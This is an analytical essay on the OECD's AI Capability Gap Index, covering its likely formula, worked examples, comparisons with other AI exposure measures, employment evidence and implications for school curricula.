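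AI can do this kind of work reasonably well. In the ADeLe project, GPT-4o's ratings of test questions agreed closely with the consensus of five people. But a job description leaves out much of what a rater needs, while a test question contains nearly all of it. A receptionist's job description may mention greeting visitors but not how often they are angry. An obvious check would be to have job experts rate some occupations without showing the AI their ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

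Errors in the levels would matter a great deal if the OECD adds up the gaps. Suppose a rater sets the requirements one level too high on three scales where the occupation needs exactly what AI can do. The occupation's score would then be 3 points too high, which is more than the difference between office work and sales in the published results. Averaging over a group of occupations partly cancels out random errors, but it wouldn't correct for a rater who always sets the requirements slightly too high.

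The AI side of the comparison consists of only nine numbers, but each affects hundreds of occupations. The paper's abstract refers to "current AI systems" without giving a date. When the index was published, the OECD had released no ratings newer than those of November 2024, so the index almost certainly uses those, which were by then 18 months old. If the OECD did use newer, unpublished ratings, outsiders could not reproduce the scores, which would conflict with its promise of a transparent measure.

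### Working out the formula

The simplest formula that fits the published scores has two steps:

1. On each scale, subtract AI's level from the level the occupation requires. If AI's level is the same or higher, the gap is zero.
2. Add up the nine gaps.

The index appears to be a sum of the gaps on the nine scales. Digital Watch calls it a "total gap index", and several groups of occupations have scores above 5, which is too high for a plain average. In the ratings the OECD published in 2025, AI is at level 3 on four scales and level 2 on five. Even an occupation that required level 5 on everything would therefore have an average gap of only 2.6, while its total gap would be 23.

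The index could still be a sum that the OECD has converted to another range, such as 0 to 10, or one that gives some scales more weight than others. It also probably ignores any surplus. If it counted surpluses, AI's advantage in one domain could cancel out a shortfall in another. A clerk's job that required only level 1 on most scales would also score well below zero, but the press reports put such jobs "at or near zero".

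A sum treats one gap of 3 as equal to three gaps of 1, although these can mean different things for a worker. If AI falls far short in social interaction but meets the job's other requirements, an employer might redesign the job so that a person deals with the clients and AI does the rest. If AI falls slightly short in language, problem solving and vision, it may make small mistakes throughout the job, and a person would have to check all its work.

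### The teacher's task, with numbers

In 2025 the OECD used the O*NET task of adapting teaching methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests as an example. It rated the task 5 in language because the teacher has to explain things clearly to learners with different skill levels, cultural backgrounds and learning styles, and tailor feedback to them. The task got a 4 in problem solving because the teacher has to interpret a complicated social situation, work out what is keeping a student or a group from understanding, and develop a way around it. It got a 5 in social interaction because it involves building rapport, responding to emotional cues and coping with ambiguity while keeping the class motivated.

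| Scale | Level the task requires | AI, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for three scales** | | | **7** |

The total is 7 before counting the other six scales, which could only add to it. The published score for the whole group of occupations in educational instruction is lower, at 5.8, and the difference has several possible explanations.

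The most likely explanation is that the index rates whole occupations. Adapting lessons to individual students is among the harder things a teacher does, and a rater might choose lower levels for the job as a whole, which also includes taking the register and supervising lunch. If the OECD rated teaching at 4 in language, social interaction and problem solving, the three gaps would be 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5, which would leave 0.8 for the other six scales. The group score is also an average over many occupations. In the US classification, the group includes teaching assistants and library technicians, whose work is presumably less demanding on these scales than a teacher's.

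The OECD described its 2025 levels as tentative and said that they needed further validation and expert review, so it may have revised them. Newer AI ratings would also lower the total. If AI were rated 4 in language, for example, the task's score would be 6.

Converting the sum to a range from 0 to 10 would reverse the comparison. The 7 points would become 3.0, and the other six scales would have to add the remaining 2.8. That is possible, since a teacher also needs knowledge, creativity and good judgement about what she doesn't know. The example therefore can't establish which formula the OECD used, but it shows that the score depends heavily on whether one rates the most demanding task or the job as a whole.

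### Results by occupational group

The scores below come from two press reports, InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026).

| Occupational group | Gap index | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | Both |
| Production | 2.0 | InvestmentNews |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | Both |
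| Sales | 2.6 | Both |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 | Il Foglio |
| Management | 5.5 | Il Foglio |
| Health professionals | 5.7 | Il Foglio |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 | Both |
| Legal | 5.8 | Both |
| Community and social service | 6.4 | Both |

The two reports give the same scores for all six groups they both cover, so those scores are unlikely to be misprints. Il Foglio leaves out production, which falls between office work and food preparation, but Digital Watch lists the four most exposed groups in the same order as InvestmentNews. The paper's abstract gives no scores, but it confirms the general pattern that AI is closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from work that requires judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility.

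The occupations at or near zero are billing clerks, word processors, file clerks, data entry keyers, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks. Those at the other end are chief executives, lawyers, judges, firefighters, psychiatrists, ophthalmologists and anaesthesiologists. Il Foglio adds psychologists and the police.

The high scores have different causes. A judge's work is mostly language and reasoning, while a firefighter has to move through an unmapped burning building. The OECD mentions responsibility as something the least exposed occupations have in common, but none of the nine scales measures it. Even if AI reached level 5 on every scale, a society may want a human judge because somebody has to answer for the verdict.

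The difference between office work and the legal or social professions is large enough to remain even if there is considerable error in the levels. The order in the middle is less certain because production and sales are only 0.6 apart. Raising the requirement by one level on one scale for most production jobs could reverse their order.

Even the score for office work depends on a close decision about AI's language level, which a stricter rule would have set at 2 instead of 3. The group's score would then rise from 0.8 to 1.8, assuming that every office occupation requires at least level 3 in language and that the score is a plain sum.

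The near-zero scores are also hard to reconcile with the OECD's own scale for metacognition. Its examples include completing some paperwork at level 4 and finding a file from a vague name at level 5, both everyday tasks for a file clerk. AI was at level 2, so the gap would be 2 for the paperwork and 3 for the file search. A clerk who does either shouldn't have a score near zero.

The levels a café worker's job requires can be inferred from the examples on the scales, though these are not the OECD's own ratings. Unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task in manipulation. Working among customers and handling several loosely defined jobs takes about level 3 in robotic intelligence, and reading a guest's body language takes level 3 in social interaction. Coping with the changing surroundings of a busy café takes level 4 on the knowledge scale. The gaps between these levels and AI's current ones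 are 2, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 5, twice the published score of 2.5 for food preparation and serving.

The teacher, the clerk and the café worker all appear less exposed when rated by the level descriptions than in the published index. This may be because the OECD rated each occupation by its typical tasks rather than its hardest ones. That would be defensible, since most of a clerk's filing is routine. But a score of zero would then mean that AI can do the usual work, and the OECD shouldn't treat it as a sign that full automation is possible. Rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 10 would lower the café worker's score to 2.2, close to the published figure, but it wouldn't explain the clerk's score.

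A zero also depends on the assumption that an employer can get all the required capabilities in one working system. For bookkeeping, someone would have to connect an LLM, which can read a supplier's email, to accounting software, which keeps exact records. This is an ordinary software project, but it takes time and money.

### How the press read the scores

InvestmentNews introduces the index as showing which workers face "the most immediate displacement risk", and dates that risk to "now" for much of the clerical workforce. The article later reports the OECD's caveat that the index measures potential exposure, and that displacement also depends on the cost of adoption, regulation, how well organisations cope and social choice. The opening claim goes well beyond what a capability index can support, particularly if the AI ratings were from 2024.

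Il Foglio used the index to estimate that about 1.8 million workers in Italy are theoretically exposed, but said they aren't about to lose their jobs. The newspaper used Italian statistics to add up the workers in office and procedural occupations. The largest categories are general administration (800,000 workers), secretarial work (337,000), warehouse, stock and logistics administration (247,000), and accounting (215,000). Four smaller categories bring the total to 1.86 million.

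The newspaper made this estimate itself and classed workers as either exposed or not, but the index sets no cut-off between the two. A limit of 1 would include office support as a group, and a limit of 3 would also include production, food service and sales, which employ many more people. The estimate also relies on Italian secretaries doing much the same work as American ones, since the levels come from US job descriptions.

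### If AI's cognitive capabilities rise by one level

The OECD wants the measure to help assess AI's effects over the next 5 to 10 years, but the index describes a single point in time. To look ahead, the OECD can raise AI's levels on the scales and recalculate the gaps. This is easy because the job requirements stay the same.

According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would spread beyond clerical work to jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to some managers and life scientists.

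The arithmetic helps explain why these groups come next. Suppose five of the scales count as cognitive: language, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, and knowledge. Each time AI rises one level on a scale, a job's score falls by one point, but only if the job requires a higher level than AI already has. The table uses a plain sum to compare the two cases above with an analyst, whose levels are invented for illustration.

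| Work | Gaps in the cognitive domains | Other gaps | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 1 each in language, problem solving, metacognition and knowledge | None | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's task | 2 in language, 2 in problem solving | 3 in social interaction | 7 | 5 |
| Café worker | 1 in knowledge | 2 in manipulation, 1 in robotic intelligence, 1 in social interaction | 5 | 4 |

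The analyst goes from moderately exposed to fully exposed in one step because AI was only slightly short on many scales. The café worker's score barely changes because most of the gaps are physical or social. A group can therefore look safe on the index even if one more round of AI progress would bring its score to zero. Office workers' score would barely change because it is already close to zero.

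The OECD meant each level to represent a breakthrough, so the scenario, in which AI rises one level on all five scales, assumes five breakthroughs at once. InvestmentNews makes the rise sound small when it writes of AI advancing "by even one level". The evidence since 2024 doesn't show a dependable rise on any of the five scales.

AI agents arguably show level 3 metacognition in software already, but not in most other computer work. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it compares every occupation with the same nine AI ratings. It therefore probably understates programmers' exposure and may overstate that of people who spend the day booking travel on websites.

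A scenario for robots would produce a different list. InvestmentNews compares a data entry keyer with a warehouse worker. Both may be highly exposed, but they would need quite different retraining. A single number can't show this, so a labour ministry would need the nine separate gaps to plan courses.

### From scores to scenarios

In the 2025 proposal, the gap was meant to start a discussion with people from the occupation. They would consider whether society wants AI to do a task, whether a system that can do it exists or is on the way, and what would have to change for people to work alongside it. The OECD would then write short scenarios of how the work might look and have the industry, education and training providers, and AI experts check them. It also proposed comparing countries and regions so that governments could see where exposure is concentrated.

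In the OECD's sample scenario, AI is at the midpoint of the problem-solving scale. It is strong in science, medicine and engineering, weaker in social and ethical reasoning, and has moderate physical skills. During a very hot summer, an AI system finds signs of a mosquito-borne disease in scattered datasets and recommends that the authorities declare a pandemic. AI systems then track the spread through news and social media, run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and propose a treatment. People direct the response, carry out targeted experiments on mice, distribute the vaccine and handle the ethical and social issues.

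The scenario gives a vivid picture of how people and AI might divide the work, but it fits the scale poorly. The midpoint is level 3, where someone still has to describe the situation to the system. Level 4 differs in that the system notices problems nobody has pointed out, as the AI in the story does at the very beginning. The OECD adapted the story from a research roadmap that Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman published in 2019, six years before the scales came out, which may be why the story and the scale don't match. A scenario based on the level descriptions would have had a doctor or a health agency spot the outbreak and then hand the problem to the AI.

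## Can the job measure predict what happens to work?

The AI Capability Gap Index can flag occupations whose work AI may change, but it can't predict how many people those occupations will employ, and the OECD warns against reading it as a forecast. The index also differs from other widely used measures on which jobs are exposed, so a government's choice of measure can determine whether it worries about clerks or chief executives.

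### Three other ways to measure exposure

Felten, Raj and Seamans start from abilities, as the OECD does. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (the United Nations agency for work), describes their method. Experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assessed progress in AI applications such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged how closely each application relates to each O*NET ability, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. A job's score is the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the important ones.

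Seamans (2024) illustrates the result with surgeons and slaughterers, who both need dexterity to work on tissue. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of exposure and slaughterers at the 2nd, presumably because surgeons also rely on abilities such as reasoning. Crowd workers may know little about AI, so the researchers compared the whole group's answers with those of members who had a graduate degree and worked in computing or engineering. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the application. Some of this agreement was automatic because the whole group included these members.

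*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) rates tasks instead. A task counts as exposed if an LLM could at least halve the time it takes without a loss of quality. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. The paper has three versions of a job's score, which differ in how they count tasks that need extra software on top of the LLM. Suppose three of a job's ten tasks are exposed with an LLM alone, and four more are exposed only with extra software. The job's score is 30% if those four don't count, 50% if each counts as half, and 70% if they count in full.

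Other measures, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, are based on how people use AI. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which ranks about 800 US occupations by how much AI already does in them. Programmers ranked first, according to *Programmers, First Exposed to AI According to Anthropic* (2026), a blog article about the study.

| Measure | How a job gets its score | Jobs at or near the exposed end |
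|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Average exposure of the abilities it uses | Managers, chief executives, business professionals |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Share of tasks an LLM could speed up | Mathematicians, proofreaders, court reporters |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Actual use of AI for its tasks | Programmers |
| OECD gap index | Shortfall between AI's levels and the levels the job requires | Billing clerks, file clerks, data entry keyers |

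Ratings of what AI could do are only a fair guide to what people use it for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues with observed exposure in 756 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.64, so the ratings account for about 41% of the variation. The best version of the paper's own index reaches 0.69, but it orders the occupations no better, since the rank correlation is 0.70 for both.

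### Chief executives, teachers and programmers

The sharpest disagreement is within the OECD. Milanez (2026), a labour economist there, used Felten's measure in *Who Will Be Most Affected by AI?* to show which workers AI is most likely to affect. Her March 2026 chart put chief executives and managers among the most exposed, but two months later the OECD's gap index put chief executives among the least exposed.

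An OECD report from July 2026, *Skills in the AI Age*, helps explain the contradiction. As CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* notes, the report separates exposure from the risk of automation. It lists managers and chief executives among the most exposed, and cleaners, farm workers and kitchen helpers among the least. It bases automation risk on experts' ratings of about 100 skills from the OECD's 2022 survey, and finds the lowest risk in management and in community and social services.

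The gap index matches the second list better than the first, at least at the safe end, where management also has large gaps, as do community and social services. Food preparation is one of the index's more exposed groups, although the July report lists kitchen helpers among the least exposed. The OECD calls its index a measure of exposure, but it seems closer to a measure of whether AI could take over the whole job.

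This difference explains much of the disagreement over legal work. The ILO counts legal occupations, such as paralegals, among the highly exposed, while the gap index ranks them among the least exposed. Both can be right about the same lawyer. An LLM could speed up her searches for precedents and her contract drafting, which raises her score on a task measure regardless of her other work. But she also has to persuade judges and calm clients, and her exposure on the gap index stays low because AI is far from the ability levels this work requires.

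The OECD measure and Felten's index disagree about teachers for other reasons. A version of Felten's index for language models ranks university teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law among the five most exposed occupations. The index uses O*NET's list of abilities, which covers thinking, movement, strength and the senses, but not its separate list of social skills. It therefore treats a lecturer as someone who mainly reads, speaks and reasons. The OECD includes a scale for social interaction, which widens the gap it measures for teachers. Part of the disagreement also arises because the OECD's score for teaching covers primary schools as well as universities.

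The gap index looks weakest on computing. The ILO averages seven older and newer measures and finds business and finance, and computing and mathematics, among the most exposed groups overall. Programmers rank highest in Anthropic's usage data. The gap index ranks them just below clerical workers, but its AI ratings probably predate the spread of coding agents. Programmers may also lead Anthropic's list partly because they are quicker than other people to try such tools.

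The gap index is unusual among recent measures because its correlation with wages is very probably negative, since it places clerks and kitchen staff towards the more exposed end and judges and anaesthesiologists at the less exposed end. According to the ILO, exposure has a correlation with wages of 0.54 on Felten's index and 0.42 on Eloundou's, so better-paid jobs are more exposed on both. The much older estimates by Frey and Osborne have a correlation of −0.56, and they also rank office and administrative support among the most exposed groups.

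Other indices of AI's effect on jobs also disagree. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) analyses 11 of them and finds that two dimensions explain 77% of the differences between occupations. All 11 indices rise along the main dimension, which is roughly how much thinking a job involves. The second dimension separates measures of AI helping workers, such as Felten's, from measures of AI replacing them. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for machines. Its index correlates negatively with Felten's, so the two tend to rank jobs in opposite orders.

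The measures agree most about office work, which nearly all of them rate at least fairly high. This makes the OECD's finding on clerks its most credible one, though the agreement comes partly from shared data. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that measures that draw on O*NET don't independently confirm each other. If O*NET describes a clerk's job too narrowly, for example by leaving out phone calls to angry customers, every measure based on it will repeat the mistake.

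### Adding up levels

If the gap index is a plain sum, it treats every step on every scale as equal in size, but the levels only give an order. Nobody has measured whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The difficulty of each step between levels can change which job looks more exposed. Suppose a literary translator needs level 5 in language, where humour and tone come in, and nothing else that AI lacks. AI was at level 3, so the gap is 2. A receptionist needs level 4 in language and level 3 in both social interaction and problem solving, which gives three gaps of 1, or 3 in total. The translator looks more exposed. But if the last step in language is as hard as three ordinary steps, the translator's total becomes 4 and the receptionist looks more exposed, even though the experts' ratings haven't changed.

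Some comparisons between jobs are the same however the levels on each scale are spaced. If one job's gap is no larger than another's on any of the nine scales, that job is at least as exposed. A billing clerk's job with a gap of zero on every scale is therefore at least as exposed as any other job. Production and sales probably can't be ranked this way, since production workers need skilled hands and sales staff need social skills, so their order depends on how the measure is calculated. The OECD could mark the comparisons that hold under any spacing.

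### From a gap to a lost job

Even a perfect score would describe the job only as people do it now. The ILO calls this the assumption of static tasks and gives typewriter mechanics as an example. Their work disappeared because computers made typewriters unnecessary, not because anyone built a robot to clean typebars and align keys. An index of the time would have correctly shown a wide gap between computers and the mechanics' dexterity, but it would not have predicted the loss of their work.

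Employers can also close a gap without any progress in AI, as the OECD recognises in the case of standardised factories. Picking orders from a shelf of jumbled goods might require level 4 in manipulation, two levels above current AI. If the warehouse puts each product in its own tray at a fixed spot, the same work may require only level 2, which would close the gap. The index would still show the old gap until somebody rated the redesigned job.

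The reverse also happens, because a gap of zero need not end a job. Several things can keep a person in it:

- **Cost:** a system has to be cheaper than the worker, and the ILO notes that a task may not be worth automating where wages are low.
- **Regulation:** a law may require a qualified person to do or sign off the work.
- **Liability:** when the accounts are wrong, somebody has to answer for them, and a firm may keep a bookkeeper for that reason alone.
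- **Bottlenecks:** an AI that drafts an invoice in seconds saves little if a manager approves invoices only on Fridays.

What happens to work also depends on demand. InvestmentNews cites Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the US brokerage LPL Financial, who applies the Jevons paradox to AI. Under this paradox, people may use more of a resource in total when each job needs less of it. Roach's example is US diagnostic imaging centres, which are hiring because cheaper scans have brought in more patients, although many people expected them to cut staff as AI took over more of the analysis.

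The effect on jobs depends on how much staff time AI saves per scan and how much the number of scans grows. In an invented example, AI cuts the staff time per scan by 40%. If a centre then does 50% more scans, it needs 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times its old staff, a loss of one job in ten. If it does twice as many, it needs 1.2 times its old staff, so it hires. Staffing stays the same if scans increase by 67%. The same calculation works for any job. The gap index gives no information about the number of scans, and neither do Felten's or Eloundou's measures.

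Roach contrasts the imaging centres with bookkeeping, where demand for workers has fallen, which is consistent with the index. However, one month's payroll report is weak evidence, and ordinary accounting software may explain as much of the decline as AI does.

### What firms do with AI

Firms use AI far less than they could, judging by the index. In 2025, 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees in OECD countries used AI, as did 52% of those with 250 or more, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026), a news agency report on an OECD publication. The 20% is nearly three times the 2021 figure of 7% reported by CIOtrends.

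These figures count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports the OECD's finding that many firms use ready-made tools for isolated tasks. In a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, fewer than 10% used generative AI for work every day. If the survey included people without jobs, the share among workers is somewhat higher. The OECD estimates that adoption so far could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to multifactor productivity growth (growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain), but says the economic data don't yet fully show this potential.

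Comparing countries is a good way to test how much capability alone explains. The index gives a billing clerk in Copenhagen the same score as one in Naples, yet Il Foglio reports that 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 16.4% of Italian firms. The Italian figure was 8.2% a year earlier. Italian firms named a lack of skills as the main obstacle, followed by legal uncertainty, privacy and cost. None of these is a limit on what AI can do, although firms that have never tried AI may not know its limits.

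Adoption is also higher in information technology, professional services and finance, according to Nairametrics. These sectors employ many of the workers Felten's and Eloundou's measures rank highest. Every sector has clerks, so adoption would probably be more even across sectors if firms mainly used AI where the OECD's gap is smallest.

### Employment in exposed jobs

Economists usually test exposure measures by asking whether employment has grown more slowly in exposed occupations than in others. But AI could raise or lower employment. Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), in the French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, explain that AI may replace workers whose tasks it can do but may also make workers more productive, which stimulates activity.

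Before LLMs, AI's effects on employment roughly cancelled out or were too small to see. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), an OECD paper, adapted Felten's index to 23 countries and matched it to labour force surveys. It found no clear relationship overall between exposure and employment growth, but among occupations with high computer use, the more exposed ones grew faster. These results are about the AI of the 2010s, so they're weak evidence about chatbots and agents, but they show that employment can grow in occupations with high exposure scores.

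More recent evidence is mixed. Coface's *The Next Automation Frontier* (2026), a report by a credit insurer, finds AI "almost nowhere" in overall labour market statistics, with the first effects appearing among young, entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations and industries. It suggests that wider effects may not have appeared yet because firms still mostly use AI to assist workers without reorganising the work. The OECD's *Skills in the AI Age*, as reported in MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026), similarly says that AI often complements workers but routine jobs remain at risk. The OECD's 2026 Employment Outlook is more optimistic. Electron Libre's *According to the OECD, AI does not destroy jobs* reports its finding that jobs grew in the regions most exposed to technology, but this finding concerns digital technology in general.

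If AI affects young workers first, the gap index won't show it. The index has one set of required levels per occupation, so a trainee lawyer who summarises documents gets the same score as a partner who argues cases. The trainee's work probably needs lower levels on several scales. A firm could stop hiring trainees while the occupation's score stayed far from zero.

The choice of measure can also determine a study's result. If clerical employment fell by 5% and management employment grew by 5%, a researcher using the gap index would find that exposed jobs were shrinking, while one using Felten's index would find that they were growing. Anyone comparing two studies of "exposed jobs" should therefore first check which jobs the term refers to in each.

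Workers in jobs with a large gap can be harmed too. The ILO draws on research that maps occupations by the work activities they share. If AI displaces accountants and paralegals, many of them will look for work in auditing, compliance or project coordination, and competition there will rise even if AI can't do those jobs. Manual and care occupations share fewer activities with the exposed ones, which gives their workers some protection.

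The ILO recommends treating exposure scores as early warnings and reading them alongside data on employment, wages and adoption. A more demanding check is whether a score adds anything to existing measures. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tests this for a British index of exposure to generative AI by measuring how well it predicts who uses AI at work. Adding measures from earlier waves of automation barely changes the association, from 0.226 to 0.220. Adding human ratings of generative AI reduces it to 0.160, so the index still adds some predictive value.

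The OECD's abstract mentions no comparable test of the gap index. In two or three years the OECD could run one by checking whether occupations with small gaps in the May 2026 scores lost jobs, and whether the gap index predicted job losses better than Felten's or Eloundou's scores. It would have to use the original 2026 scores, which predate any of those losses, even after it updates the AI ratings.

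## What can the scales tell schools and teachers?

Schools can't wait for the job measure to be tested, because a child who started school in 2026 will probably look for a first full-time job around 2040, and ministries often take years to revise a curriculum. The scales can help show which teaching tasks AI may soon be able to do, and which skills taught to students it already has. The OECD accepts that they can't settle how a school should respond. The project's two papers on the curriculum, both from 2025, hardly used the scales.

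### From a rating to a classroom

In its June 2025 report, the OECD describes two ways AI could transform education. AI that can do a large part of teachers' tasks may change how schools teach. If software can reliably explain a topic or give feedback, teachers may spend more time mentoring students, motivating them and handling difficult relationships. AI that can do adults' tasks may change what students should learn, because schools prepare them for what society expects of adults at work, in the community and in everyday life.

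Essay marking, which isn't the OECD's own example, shows how the reasoning gets from a rating to a possible change.

1. The OECD's experts rated AI at level 3 in language.
2. An analyst decides which levels the task requires. Scoring essays is a typical level 3 task on the language scale.
3. The analyst compares the two and finds no gap in language. If the task needs nothing else that AI lacks, AI could do it.
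4. Teachers could therefore hand over the marking and use the time for something else.
5. A school or ministry decides whether it wants this.

The last step is openly a value judgement. Parents may want a person to be responsible for a grade, and a teacher who marks 30 essays also learns which students are struggling. But values already come in at step 2, when the analyst defines the task, because that requires a view of what marking is for. If marking means giving a score, level 3 may be enough. If it means showing a student that somebody has followed her argument and knows how she could improve it, the task is closer to adapting lessons to individual students, which the OECD tentatively put at level 5 in language and social interaction.

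Even if AI can write a routine business letter, learning to write one may still be a useful goal for students, because the letter may not be the whole point of the lesson. The tasks that schools prepare students for are also harder to list than the tasks in a job, because O*NET covers paid jobs but not voting, reading a tenancy agreement or helping a child with homework.

The OECD says that the indicators don't answer such value questions and only highlight where major change is technically feasible. But it also suggests that creativity and ethical judgement may become more important as learning goals. The ratings don't support this for creativity, where AI was at level 3, its highest rating on any scale, and ethical judgement has no scale of its own. The suggestion may still be right, but it rests on a view about people and schools rather than on the ratings. The ratings give more reason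 to emphasise collaboration, since AI was at level 2 in social interaction. According to Fondazione Agnelli's *AI adoption in the education system*, a notice of an OECD report written for Italy, several countries working to align curricula with changing skill demands are putting renewed emphasis on collaboration and on critical and ethical reasoning.

The OECD also says that AI outperforms students on many school assessments, including PISA, although its *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-4 still did worse than students in mathematics.

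### A science workshop

The project considered learning goals before it had finished the scales. In September 2024 it held a workshop in Washington with the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, where seven specialists in science education spent a day and a half discussing what schools should teach if AI became very good at science. The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn in a future of powerful AI?*, a short paper published in May 2025, presents the results.

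Because there were no scales to use, the OECD wrote a scenario in which AI soon outperforms even experts in all scientific reasoning and problem solving, but remains worse than people at physical tasks and at social tasks that depend on the senses and movement. Most people in the scenario still have jobs, but they can no longer compete with AI on the scientific parts of their work. The specialists also received ten short stories set in this future. In one, an AI assistant manages a young woman's diabetes, while a nurse treats minor wounds and runs an arthritis group without needing much advanced science.

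The OECD says the scenario goes beyond the scales, which stop at human equivalence. The AI in the scenario would also be hard to rate on the current problem-solving scale, which gives one level for all kinds of reasoning, because it is superhuman in science but may still struggle with less structured everyday problems.

Some participants doubted that AI would ever come up with a truly new scientific theory. They also thought the scenario ignored inequality and political conflict. The OECD explained that it was a thought experiment, and the group rewrote the assumptions in its own words. In the new version, AI does many of the tasks that people now do in science and engineering, and the labour market changes substantially. This is much milder than AI outperforming every expert, so we can't learn much about the original scenario from the group's conclusions.

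The specialists wanted students to become "competent outsiders", people who can understand and question scientific claims without being scientists. They added no entirely new purpose for science education. Schools would still introduce everyone to major theories such as evolution and to public issues such as climate change. They would put less weight on preparing a minority for scientific careers, on imitating what professional scientists do and on covering every discipline in full. Students would do more work on complex systems, probability and how one variable changes with another, and would learn what AI can do and when to trust it.

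For example, a unit on sound often starts with the theory of waves and set experiments. The group preferred to start from a real problem, such as traffic noise near the students' homes, and let the students ask how the sound gets there and which materials would block it.

It is doubtful how much of this follows from AI. The OECD notes that the experts had already argued for these goals regardless of AI, and saw AI as a chance to move away from a narrow focus on the labour market. Seven people who had always wanted more careers-oriented science teaching might have drawn the opposite lesson from the same scenario. The workshop is more useful as a trial of the method. The participants were sometimes unsure what to discuss. They recommended using two or three stories instead of ten, and adding several alternative futures because they found the stories too optimistic.

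### Calculators and the writing curriculum

In the working paper *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (21 November 2025), Fuster Rabella, an analyst on the project, starts from the premise that research on AI's capabilities can show which human activities AI could take over, but not what education should value. He looks at pocket calculators in the United States to see how schools have dealt with such technology before.

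In the 1970s critics feared that students would lose basic arithmetic and depend on calculators, while supporters wanted to use the time saved for realistic problems. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended less pencil-and-paper calculation with numbers of more than two digits, and more estimating and interpreting of data. About a fifth of middle school students had access to calculators in mathematics lessons in 1986, and 81% did by 1992. National tests later showed no significant relationship between calculator use and results in grade 4. In grade 8, classes that used calculators more often tended to score higher. Stronger classes may have used them more, but there was no sign of the collapse critics had feared.

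Fuster Rabella asks whether writing could change in the same way. He distinguishes transcription, which includes handwriting, spelling and punctuation, from composition, which includes planning, drafting and revising. Transcription takes up much of a young writer's working memory, and studies have found that children produce longer and better texts when they dictate. If AI took over transcription, students could concentrate on their ideas, structure and readers. In his example, pupils in grades 4 to 6 invent robots and discuss them, an AI tool drafts the stories, classmates comment, and the pupils decide which comments to use.

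The dictation studies don't quite support this example. A child who dictates still has to compose every sentence, whereas the AI in the robot project writes the first draft. Fuster Rabella says that generative AI goes further than a calculator because it also helps with composition. The studies also show that children write better texts while someone or something else transcribes for them, which doesn't prove that they become better writers.

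He doesn't conclude that schools should stop teaching writing. He advises against rushing to reform the curriculum after every advance in AI, but suggests that curriculum developers follow AI's capabilities as closely as they follow test scores. Some basic skills might eventually become optional for some students. He also considers the more radical possibility that people will read and write much less in the future, and notes that 49% of 15-year-olds in the 2018 PISA survey said they read only if they had to.

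The paper cites the beta scales in its introduction but uses none of the levels. An analyst could have applied them to writing, since the language scale puts grammatical sentences at level 2 and command of tone at level 5, which roughly matches the division between mechanical skills and writing for a particular reader. However, Fuster Rabella also cites studies in which LLMs wrote better texts than the average person, which a reader wouldn't expect from their rating of 3 on that scale.

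The scales seem most relevant to the three scenarios at the end of the paper. These depend on which human abilities AI masters fastest:

| AI progresses fastest on | Examples | Consequence for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Common abilities, which people mostly acquire without lessons | Speech, movement, everyday reasoning | Similar content, but more people need to reach a high level |
| Either basic or professional abilities | Reading and writing, or medicine and plumbing | A different mix of the two |
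| Both basic and professional abilities | All of these | The length, approach and purpose of schooling come into question |

The ratings can't yet show which scenario is under way, because the scenarios are about speed and the OECD has published ratings for only one date. Even with regular updates, the scales' categories wouldn't match those in the scenarios, because the language scale combines speech, a common ability, with reading and writing, which are basic ones.

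### Reasons to teach what AI can already do

People may need to have an ability themselves to check AI's work. LLMs hallucinate, and a student who knows nothing about the subject is unlikely to notice. An AI literacy framework the OECD published in June 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*, people will need to understand AI's limitations and how to evaluate its output.

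But checking a result doesn't always take the same skill as producing it. Someone who estimates that 412 times 19 is about 8,000 will notice if the calculator shows 78,280, even if they can't do the long multiplication. The mathematics teachers' recommendations of 1980 included more mental estimation. Such a shortcut is harder to find for writing. A student who has never built an argument may not see what is wrong with one that an AI has written.

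How much people need to check AI's work also depends on how reliable it becomes. Fuster Rabella expects people to delegate more tasks, even complex ones, once they can do so safely. To decide whether students still need to check AI's sums or history essays, a school would need an error rate, which the ratings don't include.

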